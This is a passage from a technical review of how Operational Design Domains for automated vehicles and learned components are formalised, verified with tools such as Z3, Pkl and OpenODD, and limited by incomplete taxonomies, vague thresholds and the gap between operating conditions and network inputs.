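The function takes one value for each attribute, and the ODD is the set of all combinations of values for which it returns true. ASAM compares this to a database query. If a table had a row for every possible situation, the query would select the rows that meet the ODD's conditions.

ASAM wants the language to classify every situation as either inside or outside the ODD, even "uncertain" or "fuzzy" ones. It also wants the language to give an answer for every attribute in the taxonomy, which would make it complete only relative to that taxonomy.

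Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, builds such a function from statements that each compare one attribute with one value, using a sign such as =, < or ≥. A specification is a statement, the negation of a specification, or two specifications joined by "and". Shakeri leaves conditionals to future work, but the grammar can already express them. "If it is raining, the speed is at most 40" means the same as "it is not the case that it is raining and the speed is above 40", which uses only "not" and "and".

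In this scheme the current operational domain (COD) is a list of values, one per attribute, and it belongs to the ODD exactly when the specification is true for those values. Shakeri also separates the ODD from its specification. The ODD may contain infinitely many combinations of values, since speed and rainfall vary continuously, but the specification is a finite text that a program can store.

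### One ODD in three notations

Consider a hypothetical feature with this ODD:

> The feature operates on divided roads with lanes at least 3.7 m wide, in rain below 2.5 mm/h. Its maximum speed is 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h in rain.

To turn this into a formula, let *d* be true if the road is divided. Let *w* be the lane width in metres, *r* the rainfall in mm/h averaged over one minute at the vehicle, and *v* the vehicle's speed in km/h. For now, suppose that the taxonomy contains only these four attributes, so that the choice of mode makes no difference. The ODD is then:

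```
d ∧ (w ≥ 3.7) ∧ (r < 2.5) ∧ (r = 0 ⇒ v ≤ 70) ∧ (r > 0 ⇒ v ≤ 40)
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then". An if-then part is false only when its condition holds and its consequence does not. On a dry day, the last part is therefore true at any speed, and the part before it limits the speed to 70.

ASAM's concept paper has a notation based on its language for test scenarios, in which each line beginning with `keep` is a constraint that must hold. In that style, the ODD looks like this:

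```
feature_odd: ODD:
    keep(road.divided == true)
    keep(lane_width >= 3.7m)
    keep(rainfall_rate < 2.5mm_per_h)
    keep(rainfall_rate == 0mm_per_h => speed <= 70kph)
    keep(rainfall_rate > 0mm_per_h => speed <= 40kph)
```

A program can now evaluate the ODD for any set of current conditions. The table shows the results for three moments on the same divided road, with 3.75 m lanes.

| | Dry afternoon | Light shower | Heavier shower |
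|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0 mm/h | 1.2 mm/h | 4 mm/h |
| Speed | 65 km/h | 65 km/h | 35 km/h |
| Divided road | true | true | true |
| Lane at least 3.7 m | true | true | true |
| Rain below 2.5 mm/h | true | true | false |
| If dry, at most 70 km/h | true | true | true |
| If raining, at most 40 km/h | true | false | true |
| Result | inside | outside | outside |

The two showers give the same result but require different responses. In the light shower, the vehicle can return to its ODD by slowing to 40 km/h. In the heavier one, no speed is acceptable, and the feature has to hand over control or stop. The program therefore has to report which part of the formula failed as well as the overall result.

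The light shower also reveals a gap in the original description. When the rain starts, a vehicle travelling at 65 km/h is immediately outside its ODD, although its speed was allowed until then. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it takes about three and a half seconds to slow to 40 km/h. The developer could allow a few seconds for this, or treat the lower speed as a target that the vehicle must reach after rain begins. The formula includes neither option, and Shakeri's grammar cannot express how long a statement may go unmet.

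### Mistakes that formal notation exposes

A person can read the example's two sentences without noticing that "dry" could mean either that no rain is falling or that the road surface is dry. The formula uses only rainfall, so it allows 70 km/h on a soaked road as soon as the rain stops. If the developer meant a dry surface, the formula needs a fifth attribute.

Limits in an ODD can be ambiguous at their exact values. In one of Shakeri's examples, the prose allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h but the formula requires a speed below 60, so only the prose allows exactly 60. For the rain bands in PAS 1883, Khastgir ends moderate rain and begins heavy rain at 7.6 mm/h without stating which band includes that value. For cloud cover, one okta counts as both clear and partly cloudy. These weather overlaps would not matter to a forecaster, but a program has to assign each value to one category, and a gauge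 that rounds to one decimal place will sometimes read exactly 7.6.

The mislabelled curve limit in the PAS 1883 annex is a worse case. Taken literally, it allows only radii under 2 mm. Writing the rule in a formal language does not correct it, because `radius < 0.002m` is a valid constraint. The mistake can be detected only when someone supplies another fact, such as the range of radii on real roads. ASAM's concept paper lets an author declare an attribute's unit, minimum and maximum. If the declared minimum radius is 5 m, a program can report that no curve satisfies the rule.

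ASAM's own examples show how easily a translation goes wrong. The concept paper gives most of its examples in two notations, and in several cases they do not match:

- An attribute called "too cold" applies below 20 °C in one notation and below −20 °C in the other.
- In an ODD for a T-junction, one version requires left-hand traffic and the other declares it unsuitable.
- A vehicle with a top speed of 80 km/h is supposed to slow to 40 km/h or less in heavy fog. One version says this, but the other rules out speeds above 40 in heavy fog and then makes an exception for heavy fog when it allows speeds up to 40. The vehicle may not drive in heavy fog at all.

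These are slips in a draft, and ASAM presented both notations as proposals. But each line looks reasonable on its own, and a reviewer could easily approve it. Formal notation helps because a program can search for conditions on which the two versions disagree, such as an air temperature of 10 °C.

### OpenODD 1.0.0 and the Pkl templates

ASAM (2025) released the finished standard, OpenODD 1.0.0, on 3 April 2025. Staff from Volkswagen, Bosch and the Met Office, among others, wrote it. The standard centres on a data model that defines the concepts in an ODD and how they relate, independently of any file format. Users can write an ODD in YAML (a plain-text format of indented names and values), a spreadsheet or ASAM's scenario language, and translate between these formats. A spreadsheet works because its rows can hold rules as well as single attributes. The standard also covers the OD, COD and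 TOD, so a place and a product can be described in the same format.

OpenODD provides a way to write an ODD but leaves the choice of attributes to others. Shakeri (2024), in *SafeTRANS2024 ODD in AVs*, notes that ASAM does not intend to develop another taxonomy. Two OpenODD files are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same taxonomy and their attributes have the same meanings.

ASAM's concept paper shows why the meaning matters by comparing a vehicle's ODD with one that a city has written for its streets. The city's ODD has speeds up to 60 km/h, which describes other traffic. The vehicle's has speeds up to 50 km/h, which describes how fast it can drive itself. The vehicle can drive in the city as long as it can cope with others doing 60, so a program that compared the two speeds by name would raise a false alarm. The real mismatches are cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow,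 which the city expects and the vehicle can't handle.

Skoglund and colleagues instead treat an ODD as a configuration file, using templates written in Pkl. Apple developed this language to manage the many settings of a family of products, and it can check each setting against a rule. Skoglund and colleagues filled in their ISO 34503 template for one sample ODD, in Sweden with right-hand traffic. The template caps lane speed limits at 30. When they entered 31, Pkl rejected the file and identified the line with the broken rule.

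They then judged the work against eight criteria of their own. It fully met five, including automatic validation and protection against accidental changes, and partly met the other three. Pkl has no built-in way to trace versions and requirements, the templates do not refer back to the taxonomy's wording, and comparing two ODDs is left to future work. The approach is restrictive throughout, and the ODD's author must specify each parameter or accept its default.

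The template only allows an author to write lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 m, so Pkl would reject the 3.7 m lanes of the worked example. The sample ODD gives a width of 2.8 m without specifying whether that is a minimum or an exact value, so a program could not determine whether a 3 m lane is within the ODD. The speed limit has no unit, so 30 could be km/h or m/s. ASAM's concept paper would require a unit.

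### VeriODD and what a solver proves

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) goes further and hands the ODD to a solver. The tool translates an ODD from YAML into SMT-LIB, a standard language for logical problems, and passes the result to Z3, which searches for values that make a set of formulas true. Z3 returns SAT (for "satisfiable") if such values exist and UNSAT if it establishes that there are none. Engineers previously did the translation by hand, which was slow and led to errors.

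VeriODD uses Z3 to run two checks on an ODD. The consistency check gives Z3 the ODD alone to determine whether any conditions satisfy it. An UNSAT result means that the rules contradict one another, so the feature can never operate. The membership check adds the current conditions as fixed values and tests whether the ODD can still be true.

The main example is a parking system from an earlier study. It needs a parking area more than 12 m long, on a curve. It excludes any place with both a puddle or snow on the surface and a parking position on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. Rafie and colleagues tested a 13 m area on a curve, with snow, on the shoulder. Z3 returned UNSAT because the snow and the shoulder together trigger the exclusion. When they removed the exclusion from the query, Z3 returned SAT.

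They also ran the tool on a car manufacturer's material, which they could not publish, and report that it worked as intended. They wrote 145 tests that compare its translations with expected outputs. In a speed test, they checked between 10 and 5,000 sets of current conditions against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of sets. These results are good evidence that the translation works and that the method can handle large ODDs, but they don't show whether the rules in any of the ODDs were right.

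The parking example illustrates that difference. It excludes puddles and snow but not ice. If the surface were icy, the formula would be true and the system could park on the shoulder. Z3 would not detect this omission, because the rules are consistent and the icy surface satisfies them.

Missing values can also make the result misleading. If a sensor fails and the current conditions include no value for the surface, Z3 can assign any surface, so it assigns one without puddles or snow and returns SAT. SAT means that the conditions are inside the ODD if every value is fixed, but only that they might be if a value is missing. To prove that the vehicle is inside, Z3 must return UNSAT when asked whether the known values are compatible with being *outside* the ODD.

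When every value is known, a program can check membership without a solver by evaluating the formula directly, as in the table of showers. A solver is more useful for questions about all conditions at once. For example, an engineer could ask whether the feature in the worked example can ever exceed 70 km/h inside its ODD. The answer ought to be no, but Z3 would return SAT with a rainfall of, say, −1 mm/h. That value is below 2.5, but neither speed limit applies to it, because one covers zero rainfall and the other covers rainfall above zero. Negative rainfall is impossible, but a faulty gauge could report it, and the formula would then allow 200 km/h. Adding *r* ≥ 0 to the formula excludes negative values.

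The same kind of query can catch the error in ASAM's fog example if the engineer asks specifically whether the vehicle can ever drive in heavy fog. An ordinary consistency check would miss the error, because the vehicle can still drive in clear weather, which makes the ODD as a whole satisfiable. To compare a vehicle with a city, a solver can search for conditions that are expected in the city but excluded by the vehicle's ODD, such as the presence of cyclists.

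All these proofs start from attribute values that something else supplies. Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the COD "measured by an AV's sensors" satisfies the specification, while ISO defines the COD as the conditions that actually exist around the vehicle. If the rainfall is really 2.7 mm/h but the gauge reports 2.3, the solver correctly finds that the measured conditions satisfy the specification, even though the vehicle is outside its ODD.

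Shakeri leaves measurement error as an open problem. Tightening the limit is one partial remedy. If the gauge is never wrong by more than 0.3 mm/h, a vehicle that drives only when the reading is below 2.2 mm/h will never drive in rain of 2.5 mm/h or more, but it will sometimes not drive in rain as light as 1.9 mm/h. This remedy also requires knowing the largest possible error, which is feasible for a rain gauge but much harder for an attribute such as "clear lane markings", whose value may come from another neural network.

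## Whether the boundary can be complete and exact

When a program reports that a vehicle is inside its ODD, the vehicle should be in conditions like those in which the system passed its tests. The vehicle may not be in such conditions, even if the program's logic is correct. The ODD may omit an attribute that matters, include it without a definite limit, or set a definite limit on a quantity that nobody can measure where the vehicle is.

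| Defect | Example for a motorway feature | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | Stripes of shadow that roadside trees cast across the lanes | Nobody plans a test with striped shadows |
| Vague threshold | "Blurred" lane markings | Two testers disagree about whether a worn line is inside the ODD |
| Quantity that nobody can measure at the vehicle | Rainfall over the last ten seconds | Testers can produce the rain on a track, but the car can't tell when it meets the same rain on the road |

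Fixing one defect in the boundary can create another. For example, a developer who adds an attribute for striped shadows must then decide how much contrast the stripes may have and give the car a way to measure it.

### The argument from unlisted properties

The argument that an ODD cannot fully bound a network's inputs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The world has properties that no taxonomy lists.
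2. Some of these properties affect the output of a learned component.
3. An unlisted property can change while every listed attribute stays within its limits.
4. A vehicle can therefore be inside its ODD in conditions that nobody has tested.

ISO accepts that no practical ODD covers everything in the place where a vehicle operates. ASAM's OpenODD concept paper says that a taxonomy can never be exhaustive, because nobody can specify every aspect of an open world in advance. An ODD can therefore be complete only relative to its taxonomy. For example, an ODD based on PAS 1883 could be complete in this sense and still omit striped shadows.

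ISO's remedy is to define the boundary objectively and have the vehicle perform a fallback manoeuvre when it leaves the ODD. This works for snow, which is in the taxonomy, but not for an unlisted property, because a program that compares attribute values with their limits has no value for that property.

For the second premise, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of electric scooters. Many collections of training images contain none, so a network would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider a network trained on too few images of people in yellow clothing. The network might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

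The clothing example also supports the third premise. Suppose a mechanic beside a broken-down car takes off a grey coat and puts on a yellow one. The road, the rain, the light and the types of road user present are all the same as before. If *a* stands for the values of the listed attributes and *z* for everything else that affects the camera image, then:

```
image = g(a, z)
the vehicle is inside the ODD exactly when f(a) = true
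```

The function *f* doesn't take *z* as an input, so changing *z* can't make *f* false. The tests covered particular combinations of *a* and *z*, but the ODD limits only *a*.

A crash that Koopman and Widen describe shows how minor such a property can seem. A robotaxi was following an articulated bus, and its tracking system followed the front half of the bus but ignored the back half, which the robotaxi then hit. The fault may not have been in a neural network. PAS 1883 has an attribute for the type of road user but none for whether a vehicle is articulated, so an ODD that allows buses without further detail allows this one.

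The argument is valid, but it shows only that untested conditions can occur inside an ODD, not that they are common or dangerous. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track meets little variation in *z*, but a camera on a public road meets a great deal, and Abrecht and colleagues doubt that more detail would solve the problem. For path planning, engineers can describe a junction by its lanes, lights and traffic. To describe what a camera will see there, they also need the colour and texture of everything in view, and the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that nobody can in practice determine the full set of relevant properties.

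### Koopman and Fratrik's list of overlooked factors

In 2017 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, gave a short list of what an ODD should cover: road types, geography, speed range, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, used their experience of autonomous vehicle projects to fill in the "other" category. Their ODD factors include:

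- the friction, roughness and banking of the road, which can change sharply over a short distance
- glare, vibration and electromagnetic interference
- local differences in signs, such as blue stop signs
- social norms, and the signals by which road users negotiate with one another
- the age of map data, and temporary rules such as those for a hurricane evacuation
- events that are rare but in scope, such as a police traffic stop.

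PAS 1883, published the following year, has no attribute for road friction, the age of map data or the signals between drivers. It covers some of these indirectly. For example, it lists icy and wet surfaces, which affect friction, but a developer can't use them to state how much grip the vehicle needs.

Koopman and Fratrik list objects and events separately from the ODD, including street dining, funeral processions, low-flying aircraft, and chairs that some residents use to reserve parking spaces. Their list also includes harmless things that sensors can mistake for obstacles, such as a dust cloud or a bouncing drink can. Khastgir instead makes types of road user part of the ODD. Whether an ODD includes funeral processions therefore depends partly on how the developer divides up the documents, but a tester needs to know about them either way.

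*Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), a blog version of the ODD factors, uses Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh to show why a line on a map is not enough to define an ODD. The street is less than four miles from the city centre and is unofficially the steepest in the world. Its upper half is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. A developer who drew a circle around the city centre could easily include it by accident.

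Koopman and Fratrik call their own list "almost certainly incomplete". They expect a shared list to keep one company from overlooking a problem that another has already found. They note that a vehicle with a limited ODD avoids many of the items, but they caution against dismissing a combination of factors as unlikely, since unlikely events happen frequently in a large fleet.

### Excluding everything that is not listed

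A restrictive ODD excludes whatever it doesn't mention, which seems to remove the problem of unlisted properties. ASAM took this argument from *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), by the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult. According to the paper, a feature missing from the taxonomy itself is outside a restrictive ODD, but its status under a permissive ODD is undefined.

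Striped shadows are a good test of this reply. In a comment in PAS 1883, Khastgir mentions that rapid changes in shadowing can cause trouble, but none of the specification's illumination attributes describes a shadow. On a clear afternoon, all of these attributes can have permitted values while a row of trees casts striped shadows across the lane markings.

A program that applies the ODD would place this vehicle inside it, because the program can reject only values of attributes that it has. The Catapult's method for finding test scenarios has the same limitation. It first finds every taxonomy element that the ODD does not allow, then rejects any scenario that contains one. If the taxonomy runs from A to Z and the ODD allows C to Y, the query is `NOT (A OR B OR Z)`. This query accepts a scenario with striped shadows because the scenario has no label for them, although the Catapult's rule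 places it outside the ODD.

If the rule were stricter and placed every unlisted condition outside the ODD, the vehicle would never be inside it. The ODD doesn't list the shadows, but it also doesn't list the shapes of the clouds or the pattern of repairs in the asphalt. To exclude only some unlisted properties, the developer would need another list stating which ones count.

The strict reading also gives the developer an excuse for failures. If the car steers along the edge of a shadow, the developer can reply that the ODD never included striped shadows. Every crash involves something the ODD doesn't mention, so no failure could refute the claim that the system works throughout its ODD.

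The Catapult requires a "reasonable" ODD to contain only conditions that someone can predict before the vehicle commits to entering them. For example, an ODD that includes multi-lane highways but excludes being overtaken is not reasonable, because another driver could overtake at any moment. A blanket exclusion of unlisted properties also fails this requirement, because nobody can predict a property that they haven't thought of.

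The Catapult also proposes adding an "other" entry at each level of the taxonomy, so that a developer could exclude unusual junctions without naming every kind. This would work well for junctions on a fixed route, because a person with a map can check each one against the named types. For shadows, the vehicle itself would have to classify the scene as "other". The Catapult concedes that a monitoring system may miss events outside its specification, such as an asteroid landing on a highway, and says that regulators have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

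### Listing only what matters to safety

An ODD doesn't need to list every property of the world if most don't affect safety. A University of York account of automated driving accepts that understanding of the environment will never be complete and aims instead for "a sufficiently good understanding of the safety-relevant properties". *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that a specification can include too much as well as too little.

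*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a way to find these properties, using an automated parking system as its example. Engineers first draw a graph of the system's abilities and link each ability to the operating conditions it depends on, which gives them broad classes of conditions. They then break down a hazardous event in a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could contribute to it, such as poor visibility or high speed. Each contributing event suggests an attribute for the ODD.

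This method works well when engineers understand how a condition causes a failure, such as ice lengthening braking distances or fog scattering light. With a neural network, the properties that matter for safety also depend on the training images. For example, a worker's yellow jacket is a hazard only if the network was trained on too few images of such jackets. An engineer drawing a fault tree would probably regard the jacket as a safety measure, because it makes the worker easier for people to see. Retraining might remove this weakness and create another, so a list of safety-relevant properties may be correct for one version of the network and wrong for the next, even if the ODD has not changed.

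Engineers can discover some of these properties by testing a trained network. Abrecht and colleagues recommend using the ODD to plan where and when to collect data. To capture details that nobody specified, they prefer varied recordings from real roads to test tracks or synthetic images. For example, a team that records at many places and times will film yellow jackets even if nobody thought of them.

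Suppose the recordings show 10,000 pedestrians, ten of them wearing yellow, and the network misses five of those ten and five of the rest. It then detects 99.9% of all pedestrians but only half of those in yellow. A reviewer who looks at the ten failures may well notice that five were wearing yellow. With 1,000 pedestrians, only about one would be wearing yellow, too few to show a pattern.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, models an ODD by dividing the operating conditions into classes and giving each class a probability. In software testing, a uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that the cases within a class are alike for the purposes of the test. Wiesbrock formulates such a hypothesis for statistical tests of learned components and uses it to decide when the classes are fine enough to stop adding detail. Engineers then have a definite assumption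 to examine, but they could still accept it wrongly. In the example, "pedestrian in daylight on a dry road" is not a uniform class, but a team with only 1,000 pedestrians would have had little reason to divide it.

### Rare surprises and how to manage them

Koopman and Widen criticise a related assumption in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault. The standard provides for improvement after release, but depends on developers being able to find and deal with enough hazards beforehand to make the initial risk acceptable. This may be impossible if there are a great many hazards and each is very rare (a heavy-tailed distribution).

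Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of surprise, and a vehicle meets each kind once every ten million kilometres on average. It then meets a surprise of some kind about every 1,000 kilometres. A test fleet that drives a million kilometres will meet about 950 of the 10,000 kinds. If the developer then makes the vehicle handle all of those correctly, about 9,050 kinds remain, and the vehicle still meets one of them about every 1,105 kilometres.

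One response is to choose a smaller ODD. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe an ODD as an attempt to turn an open world into a closed one through assumptions. A smaller ODD reduces the risk, but the assumptions about its boundary can still be wrong. Nolte and colleagues think the only way to eliminate the risk is to drive so cautiously that the vehicle is of little use for transport. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* also uses the ODD to limit what developers must prove, and offers four general strategies for ensuring that the vehicle stays inside it.

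*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats ODD exits as inevitable in an open world. Its example safety argument has separate claims that the system classifies ODD parameter values correctly, recognises when it has left the ODD, and then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. These claims are useful because engineers can test each one. But all three could be true of a car driving through striped shadows, because no parameter describes such shadows.

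Developers can also collect evidence after release. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires them to track safety performance indicators and to use feedback from the road to find new risks. Abrecht and colleagues note that ISO 21448 also requires monitoring in the field. Developers can use this feedback to add a missing attribute to the ODD, but usually only after a vehicle has encountered the condition.

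Koopman and Widen would therefore make safety depend less on the boundary. They propose dropping the usual phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The developer would then have to show that the vehicle responds acceptably in any environment it encounters, including one that nobody foresaw. This is a sound answer to the incompleteness argument, but it means accepting that an ODD alone cannot bound what a tester must consider.

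### Vague thresholds

A vague threshold is easier to repair than a missing attribute, because the developer already knows what to make precise. The Catapult suggests keeping a readable label and attaching numbers to it. For instance, drivers could use the label "bright sunlight" while programs use the range of luminance, a measure of brightness, that defines it.

The exact value of a limit is often somewhat arbitrary. A camera that works in rain of 2.4 mm/h doesn't suddenly fail at 2.6. The limit is still useful because everyone knows which behaviour to expect on each side. All the practitioners interviewed for *Setting AI in context* (2022) accepted the J3016 definition of an ODD, though most also wanted a description of a further domain in which the system performs less well but is still safe. A developer could describe this domain by adding a second limit, perhaps allowing full speed below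 2.5 mm/h and reduced speed up to 4, and would then have two exact boundaries to test.

ISO requires developers to define attributes so that the automated driving system (ADS) can detect whether it is still within them. A precise number isn't enough to make that possible, and the clearest examples are weather conditions.

### Ten seconds of heavy rain

Consider a feature whose ODD limits rainfall to less than 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute. For 50 seconds it drizzles at 0.5 mm/h, and for the remaining ten it rains at 12 mm/h. The average for the minute is:

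```
(50 × 0.5 + 10 × 12) / 60 ≈ 2.4 mm/h
```

The vehicle is inside its ODD, although the rain was almost five times the limit for ten seconds. At 108 km/h, the vehicle travels 300 m in that time. If the developer tested only in steady rain of 2.4 mm/h, the tests had the same average rainfall rate as this minute but never exposed the camera to rain of 12 mm/h.

Averaging over ten seconds would place the burst outside the ODD. But the feature might then prompt the driver to take over because of a shower that ends before the driver responds. The feature would also need a very sensitive gauge, since ten seconds of rain at 12 mm/h leaves only a thirtieth of a millimetre of water. A gauge that counts in steps of 0.2 mm would need a minute of that rain to register one step.

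The car's movement also complicates rainfall limits. One of Khastgir's examples of a properly specified rainfall figure is the average that a meteorological rain gauge measures over a minute. The gauge stays in one place, while a car at 108 km/h covers 1.8 km in a minute. Rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, as Khastgir notes, so a perfect gauge and a perfect sensor on the car can record different one-minute averages. A developer who applies a limit from weather records to the car's sensor therefore changes what the limit means.

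Intensity also leaves out drop size. Many small drops and a few large ones can deliver the same amount of water, but Khastgir warns that they may affect the vehicle differently. As a partial remedy, PAS 1883 suggests naming the type of rain, such as showers or the rain of a large weather system. A limit on drop size would be more exact, but the Catapult points out that past weather records lack the necessary detail and current forecasts don't include it.

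### Snow, fog and the human eye

The Catapult's alternative is to describe weather by its effect, such as how far one can see. Khastgir does this for snow in PAS 1883, where the grade depends on visibility as a person would judge it. To tell light snow from moderate, a person has to judge whether they can see for a kilometre. On a bend or in a cutting, they may not be able to see that far even in clear weather. A driverless car would have to estimate this human judgement from its own sensors. The grades also apply only where snow alone reduces visibility, so snow falling through fog has no grade.

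Fog has a physical measure, the meteorological optical range, but that measure is defined for light from an incandescent lamp, weighted by the human eye's sensitivity. Khastgir notes that fog's effect on a sensor depends on the sensor's wavelength and on the number, size and composition of the fog particles. This matters for lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, often in the infrared.

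Since 5% of the lamp's light remains after the optical range *V*, the fraction that remains after a distance *x* in uniform fog is:

```
0.05^(x / V)
```

Suppose *V* is 200 m and a lidar pulse travels to a car 50 m away and back, so *x* is 100 m. If the fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens the lamp, 22% of the pulse's light remains, according to the formula. In another fog with the same optical range, the droplets might weaken the laser one and a half times as strongly per metre, leaving only 11%. An ODD that requires an optical range of at least 200 m includes both fogs, but a lidar that detects the car in the first may miss it in the second.

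## From operating conditions to the inputs a network receives

Two fogs with the same optical range can weaken a laser pulse by different amounts, so one value in an ODD can correspond to more than one lidar reading. Camera input can vary far more, because almost everything about the image that reaches the network can still change even when every attribute in the ODD has a fixed value.

### Conditions and pixels

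The earlier split between listed attributes and everything else that affects a camera image applies to any sensor. Let *x* be the input that a learned component receives, *c* the listed conditions and *u* everything else. Then:

```
x = g(c, u)
```

The ODD limits *c* but not *u*. For a camera on a motorway, *u* includes the colour of the car ahead, the repairs in the asphalt, the dirt on the lens and the camera's exposure. The function *g* represents the whole physical process that turns a scene into numbers, and nobody can write it down in full.

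An ODD typically has a few dozen attributes, while a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 6,220,800 values, three per pixel. If each value has 256 possible levels, the number of possible images has about 15 million digits. If the car stands in a traffic jam for a minute and no listed condition changes, a camera taking 30 images per second records 1,800 images with the same *c*. Sensor noise alone makes it very unlikely that any two are identical. Most of this variation is harmless, but a tester cannot use the ODD to separate the harmless part of *u* from the rest.

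It can be impossible to infer the operating conditions from an image. Suppose the ODD limits rainfall to less than 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute. An image captures a few thousandths of a second, so the same image could come at the end of a minute that averaged 2.4 mm/h or one that averaged 2.6. The vehicle is inside its ODD in the first case and outside it in the second, but the two cases cannot be distinguished from the image alone. A longer sequence of images would help with rain, but not with a geo-fence that crosses a uniform stretch of motorway.

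*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs that check an ODD while a system runs therefore usually need other sensors as well. It also describes a way to avoid this for part of the ODD, by stating that part as limits on properties of the image itself, such as brightness or contrast. A program can compute both from the pixels, so the limits and the input are in the same units, as they were for the speed limiter. But such limits exclude very little. For example, they can't exclude an upside-down picture of a motorway without also excluding the upright one, because the two have the same brightness and contrast.

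Engineers probably can't fully specify the acceptable images. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't specify the operating domain well enough, and a network can learn from examples instead.

### Networks with a few physical inputs

The gap between *c* and *x* nearly closes when a network receives only a few physical quantities. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, give the example of a learned component that an aircraft uses during take-off. Its ODD has two parameters, altitude and Mach number (the airspeed divided by the local speed of sound):

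```
0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4
−1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft
```

If these are also the network's only inputs, then *x* and *c* are the same, and a program can check the bound with four comparisons. A reviewer still can't read the network's parameters, but a computer can test the network on a fine grid of inputs instead. Steps of 0.001 in Mach number and 10 ft in altitude give 654,031 combinations, which is manageable.

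The two ranges include one impossible combination of values. An aircraft can't begin its take-off run at 15,000 ft, because no runway is that high, so Kaakai and colleagues place that point outside the ODD.

A range check can pass an input it should stop. In one example, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft. The wrong value is well within the range, so the check passes it and the network responds as if the aircraft were near the ground.

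Air temperature causes a subtler problem. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at the same true speed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. If all the training data came from cooler days, the network may receive an ordinary pair of values for which the correct output is now different. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with Mach numbers of 0.3 and 0.225. That difference is exaggerated, since at constant speed it would require air at about 190 °C. However, 30 °C of warming at 14,000 ft would lower Mach 0.3 to about 0.28. In this example, temperature is part of *u*, and a change in it alters the correct output while leaving *x* within its limits.

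American regulators have also approached machine learning through modest functions. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a tool from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that uses a compact neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial because the pilot always makes the decision. The company described the network's ODD in a paper for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which then approved a method for showing that the tool complies with the rules.

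### Inside the ODD but outside the training data

For a network that processes images, testers have to consider the training data as well as the ODD. An input is out of distribution if it is unlike those the training data were drawn from. This depends on which data the developers recorded, whereas the ODD depends on the operating conditions they declared. Dario and colleagues note that the two are unrelated in theory, so an image can be in or out of distribution whether it falls inside or outside the ODD.

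The motorway feature's ODD requires daylight, rain below 2.5 mm/h and visible lane markings. Suppose its developers recorded their training images by day, in rain of up to 10 mm/h.

| | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | A dry motorway at noon with ordinary traffic | The same motorway with an overturned lorry across two lanes, its roof towards the camera |
| Outside the ODD | The motorway in rain of 4 mm/h, much like thousands of training images | The motorway at night in heavy snow, which no training image shows |

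Tests derived from the ODD can easily miss the overturned lorry. The ODD allows lorries, but none of its attributes describes which way up they are. A tester who works through the attributes will plan drives on dry motorways with lorries in the traffic and will meet an overturned one only by chance.

A tester who looks only at the network's detections can miss the fault in rain at 4 mm/h, because the network may still detect every vehicle correctly. The fault is that the feature is still driving outside its ODD, when it should have handed over control. A detector for unusual images wouldn't help either, because these images are not unusual. The test has to treat leaving the ODD as the expected output.

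Heavy snow at night is the easiest case to catch, because checking the conditions and comparing the input with the training images can each reveal it.

Developers can change an image's row or column separately. Adding pictures of overturned lorries to the training data moves the lorry image to the left-hand column without changing the ODD. Raising the ODD's rain limit to 5 mm/h moves the rainy motorway image to the upper row without any retraining.

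The columns are less definite than the rows. A probability distribution may give almost every image some small chance, so someone has to choose how unlikely an image must be to count as "out". Dario and colleagues also distinguish two ways an image can differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the scene looks different because of the light, the weather or the sensor. In a semantic shift, it contains something new, such as an unfamiliar object or a familiar one in an odd position. An ODD reduces covariate shift by limiting weather and light, but it does less to reduce semantic shift because its attributes for objects are as coarse as "lorry".

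Neither the row nor the column determines whether the network's output is right. The network might recognise the overturned lorry and overlook an ordinary car. Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs that a particular network handles correctly its "model scope". They note that nobody can determine this set in full, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input.

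They draw the training distribution entirely inside the ODD in their diagram because they assume that developers generally collect training data to represent an ODD they have already specified. That assumption removes the lower left cell of the table. It is a reasonable aim for development, but a real dataset may not satisfy it.

### An ODD for each layer of an aircraft system

Aircraft engineers pass requirements down from the whole aircraft to its systems, subsystems, and items of hardware and software. Kaakai and colleagues propose doing the same with operating conditions, so that each level, down to the neural network, would have its own ODD.

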